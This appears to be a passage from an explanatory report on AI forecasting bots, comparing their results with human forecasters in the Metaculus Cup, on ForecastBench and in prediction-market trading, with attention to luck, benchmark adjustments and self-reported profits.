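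Making a bot more reliable may be an easier way to gain points. The maker of nostreambot traced an 80-point loss on one question to a units error, and estimated that the bot lost about 150 more points by missing ten questions. In spring 2026, only 91 points separated sixth place from seventh.

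## How do bots do in open contests and markets, and what do forecasters conclude?

Bots also compete outside the tournaments that Metaculus runs for them. They enter the Metaculus Cup alongside hundreds of people, submit forecasts to a separate benchmark called ForecastBench, and trade on prediction markets. By late 2026, the best bots were roughly level with top human forecasters in the Cup and on ForecastBench. The evidence from trading is much weaker, because most of it comes from the companies that own the bots.

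### The Metaculus Cup

In the Cup, Metaculus releases new topical questions each week and offers $5,000 in prizes over a season of about four months. Anyone can enter. Scores depend on accuracy over the whole time a question is open, so forecasters gain by answering every question early and updating often, which bots can do without effort.

| Season | Highest-placed bot | Entrants | Metaculus's simple bot | Simple bot's place among regular forecasters |
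|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Metac-o1, 25th | 617 | 25th | – |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic, 8th | about 550 | 37th | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | Mantic, 4th | 539 | 23rd | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen, 3rd | 1,130 | 33rd | 33rd of 54 |
| Summer 2026 | Mantic, 1st | 676 | – | – |

The last column counts only entrants who answered more than 75% of the questions. In summer 2025, the simple bot ranked 37th both among all entrants and within this group, so everyone above it belonged to the group. It beat more than 90% of all entrants but finished in the lower half of the group.

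Wilson and Bash both doubted, for similar reasons, that Metac-o1's 25th place in early 2025 made it a top-5% forecaster. Many of the people ranked below it had answered only one question. Metac-o1 also rose from 34th to 25th because of a single question about how high the better of Metaculus's two bots would finish. The Community Prediction scored almost four times as many points as Metac-o1 and would have placed third.

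Bots from specialist companies then overtook the simple bots. In summer 2025, Mantic, a London start-up, became the first to put a bot in the top ten. Ben Wilson of Metaculus advised treating that result with some skepticism, according to a press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In spring 2026, a bot from another forecasting company, Preseen, finished behind only two people.

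Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI won for the first time that summer, and the news agency AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) names the winner as Mantic, but an AI agent wrote the article, so the name is less certain. The article also describes all 676 beaten entrants as superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, but the Cup doesn't require entrants to have such a record.

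### Why a Cup win is weak evidence

A Cup season has only about fifty questions. In Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison, the head-to-head score between the bot team and the Pro team typically varied by about 18 points from question to question. If the score between two equally good Cup entrants varied as much, luck alone would typically separate their totals by about 127 points (18 × √50) over a season. The real figure is probably higher, because individuals disagree more than teams do.

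*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from 20 August 2026, when a bot called laertes led with 661 points. Two people followed with 621 and 588, then the bots of Cassi AI and Mantic with 557 and 533. If Mantic did win, it made up a 128-point deficit in the closing weeks.

The number of strong bots in a contest also affects how likely bots are to take the top places. Bots held five of the top ten places on that date. If those ten entrants had been equally skilled, a bot would have come first half the time, and bots would have taken both first and second place 22% of the time. Two bots at the top is therefore only weak evidence that bots are better than the best humans.

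Luck does not explain everything, however. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, compared the spring top ten with the summer top ten at that point. Two people and two bots were on both lists. If places were random among the 676 entrants, the lists would share 0.15 names on average. But Preseen-Chestnut, a bot from the company that came third in spring, was 40th in the summer standings.

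### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on far more questions than the Cup. Its president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who coined the term "superforecaster". Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. The institute generates half automatically from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed conflict. The other half come from prediction platforms, including Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus.

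ForecastBench reports accuracy on an index based on the Brier score:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. The typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, an ordinary person 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61. Even the top scores are far from perfect. A forecaster would get 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

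The institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* on 16 July 2026. AI systems had matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment because many concern one-off events. The difference from the superforecasters was not statistically significant for Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). The institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

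The main weakness is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while AI systems have been answering newer questions since then. To compare the two groups, the institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was, and it warned that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that improving AI systems were being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Superforecasters working in 2026 could also use much better AI tools.

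### Does anyone on ForecastBench beat the market?

ForecastBench's market questions include the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying this price would earn an index score of 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no higher than 70.9.

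The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. Giving them the price raised their score to 68.1, which is still worse than copying the price unchanged. These models have no access to news, so the price probably helps them more than it helps bots that can search.

Dominus then tested 527 entries individually. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The comparison puts the entries at a slight disadvantage, because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while entrants saw an older price. The older price was less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.077 for the newer one, so some of the 442 may have improved on the price they were shown.

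The superforecasters also failed the corrected test, so it does not show that people are better than AI. In separate tests, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 Brier points (p = 0.017) and Cassi beat it by 0.022 (p = 0.004). Dominus considered these tests fair because others had singled out both entrants beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark as the human standard, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it led on largely the same scores.

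The critique also means that index scores from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The score fell because the scale moved when the pool of questions became harder for the market.

### Trading on prediction markets

On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts for real money. A contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents implies a 50% chance. Manifold works similarly but uses play money. There is little published evidence on how well bots trade on these markets. Manifold supplies questions to ForecastBench, which scores forecasts rather than trades.

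Preseen's founder told Alexander that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander also relayed FutureSearch's claim that it was beating the stock market by 25%, with similar margins on Kalshi and Polymarket. He believed both claims but acknowledged that luck could explain the stock-market result. Both companies sell AI forecasts, and founders whose bots lose money have less reason to report their results.

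Growth from $35 to $2 million means doubling the money about every two weeks, but it does not require extraordinary forecasts. Suppose a bot keeps finding contracts that cost 50 cents when the true chance is 55%, and stakes a tenth of its money on each. The logarithm of its money then grows on average by

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005

per bet. Ignoring fees, it would take about 2,200 bets to turn $35 into $2 million, or ten a day for seven months. A person would struggle to research that many markets, but a program could do it easily. Alexander made the same point about speed and diligence, and noted that bots can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

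A trader also only has to forecast better than whoever set the price. In a small market, that may be a few casual users who have not looked at it for days. If news makes an event certain while the contract still costs 20 cents, the first buyer makes 80 cents, even though any informed person would have made the same forecast. These opportunities run out, and the Preseen founder said he could not repeat the feat because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

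An accurate bot can also earn nothing, because it has no reason to trade if its probability always equals the market price. The Financial Times found something similar when it tested AI on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Dominus, the AI matched the market, and the newspaper concluded that the AI lacked the judgment to spot where the market was wrong. Matching the market on rate decisions is still a sign of accuracy, because many informed traders bet on them.

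A live test of the bot AIA Forecaster was also inconclusive. Its developers compared its forecasts with prices in 64 markets in August 2025 and said that this was too few markets to show a difference in accuracy.

### How forecasters read the evidence

In May 2026, Metaculus still distrusted claims from backtests that bots had matched human forecasters. AIA Forecaster, for example, had a Brier score of 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers acknowledged that 1.65% of its search results had leaked later information. The two scores are so close that even this small share of leaks could explain the difference. Metaculus's objection does not apply to the institute's July result, because the AI systems there answered live questions. In Metaculus's own spring and summer comparisons, also on live questions, the gaps were too small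 to distinguish from zero.

Robert de Neufville changed his mind over the same period. In 2025 he had written that the best language models "still can't compete with the best human forecasters" on social and political questions. He had thought they were poor at producing new insights, but he dropped that view once they began solving open problems in mathematics. He also came to think that human judgment matters less than he had supposed, because people often use it as a shortcut when a full analysis would take too long. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board.

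De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the success of AI forecasting. But he also noted that the bots cannot read some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, and can be overconfident. He compared the Cup to an exhibition match and did not think it proved bots equal to people.

Alexander's view has moved further. In July he thought the best bots and the best people were too close to rank, and guessed that bots were slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. His evidence on finance included Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest on financial questions in which Preseen's bot had beaten every human entrant. By November he held that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

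He was less confident about other kinds of question. A conditional question asks how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on these. Forecasts about AI itself are also weak. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Alexander cited this as an example of forecasters underestimating the speed of AI progress.

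Harford is more cautious about whether bots have matched human forecasters. He was impressed by the specialised AI forecasters but stressed that they and the superforecasters had answered different questions. He also argued that people learn from making a forecast and miss that learning if a machine does it for them.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. Recent results do not refute this. They think much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the limit. If they are right, bots should catch up with the best human teams and then stop improving. Alexander disagrees with them on most things but takes this prediction seriously, and he expects a decisive answer within two years.

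### Earlier projections of parity

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated the trend on ForecastBench and projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute announced likely parity four months before the projected date. The projection was fairly accurate, though the new superforecaster forecasts could still change the result.

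Metaculus projected that simple bots on a fixed prompt would overtake the Pros around June 2027. Good scaffolding gives bots a nine-month lead, so the best bots would overtake them in about September 2026. The team of ten bots already came close to the Pro team in the spring season. Individual bots were further behind, and Wilson found that four Pros still outranked every bot in summer.

Metaculus's users did not expect a bot to win the Cup so soon. In July 2026 they gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer and a 95% chance of winning before 2030. Events with a 15% chance happen fairly often, so one such miss is little evidence of poor judgment. Alexander now expects general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude to match top humans by the end of 2026, about six months before Metaculus expects simple bots to do so.
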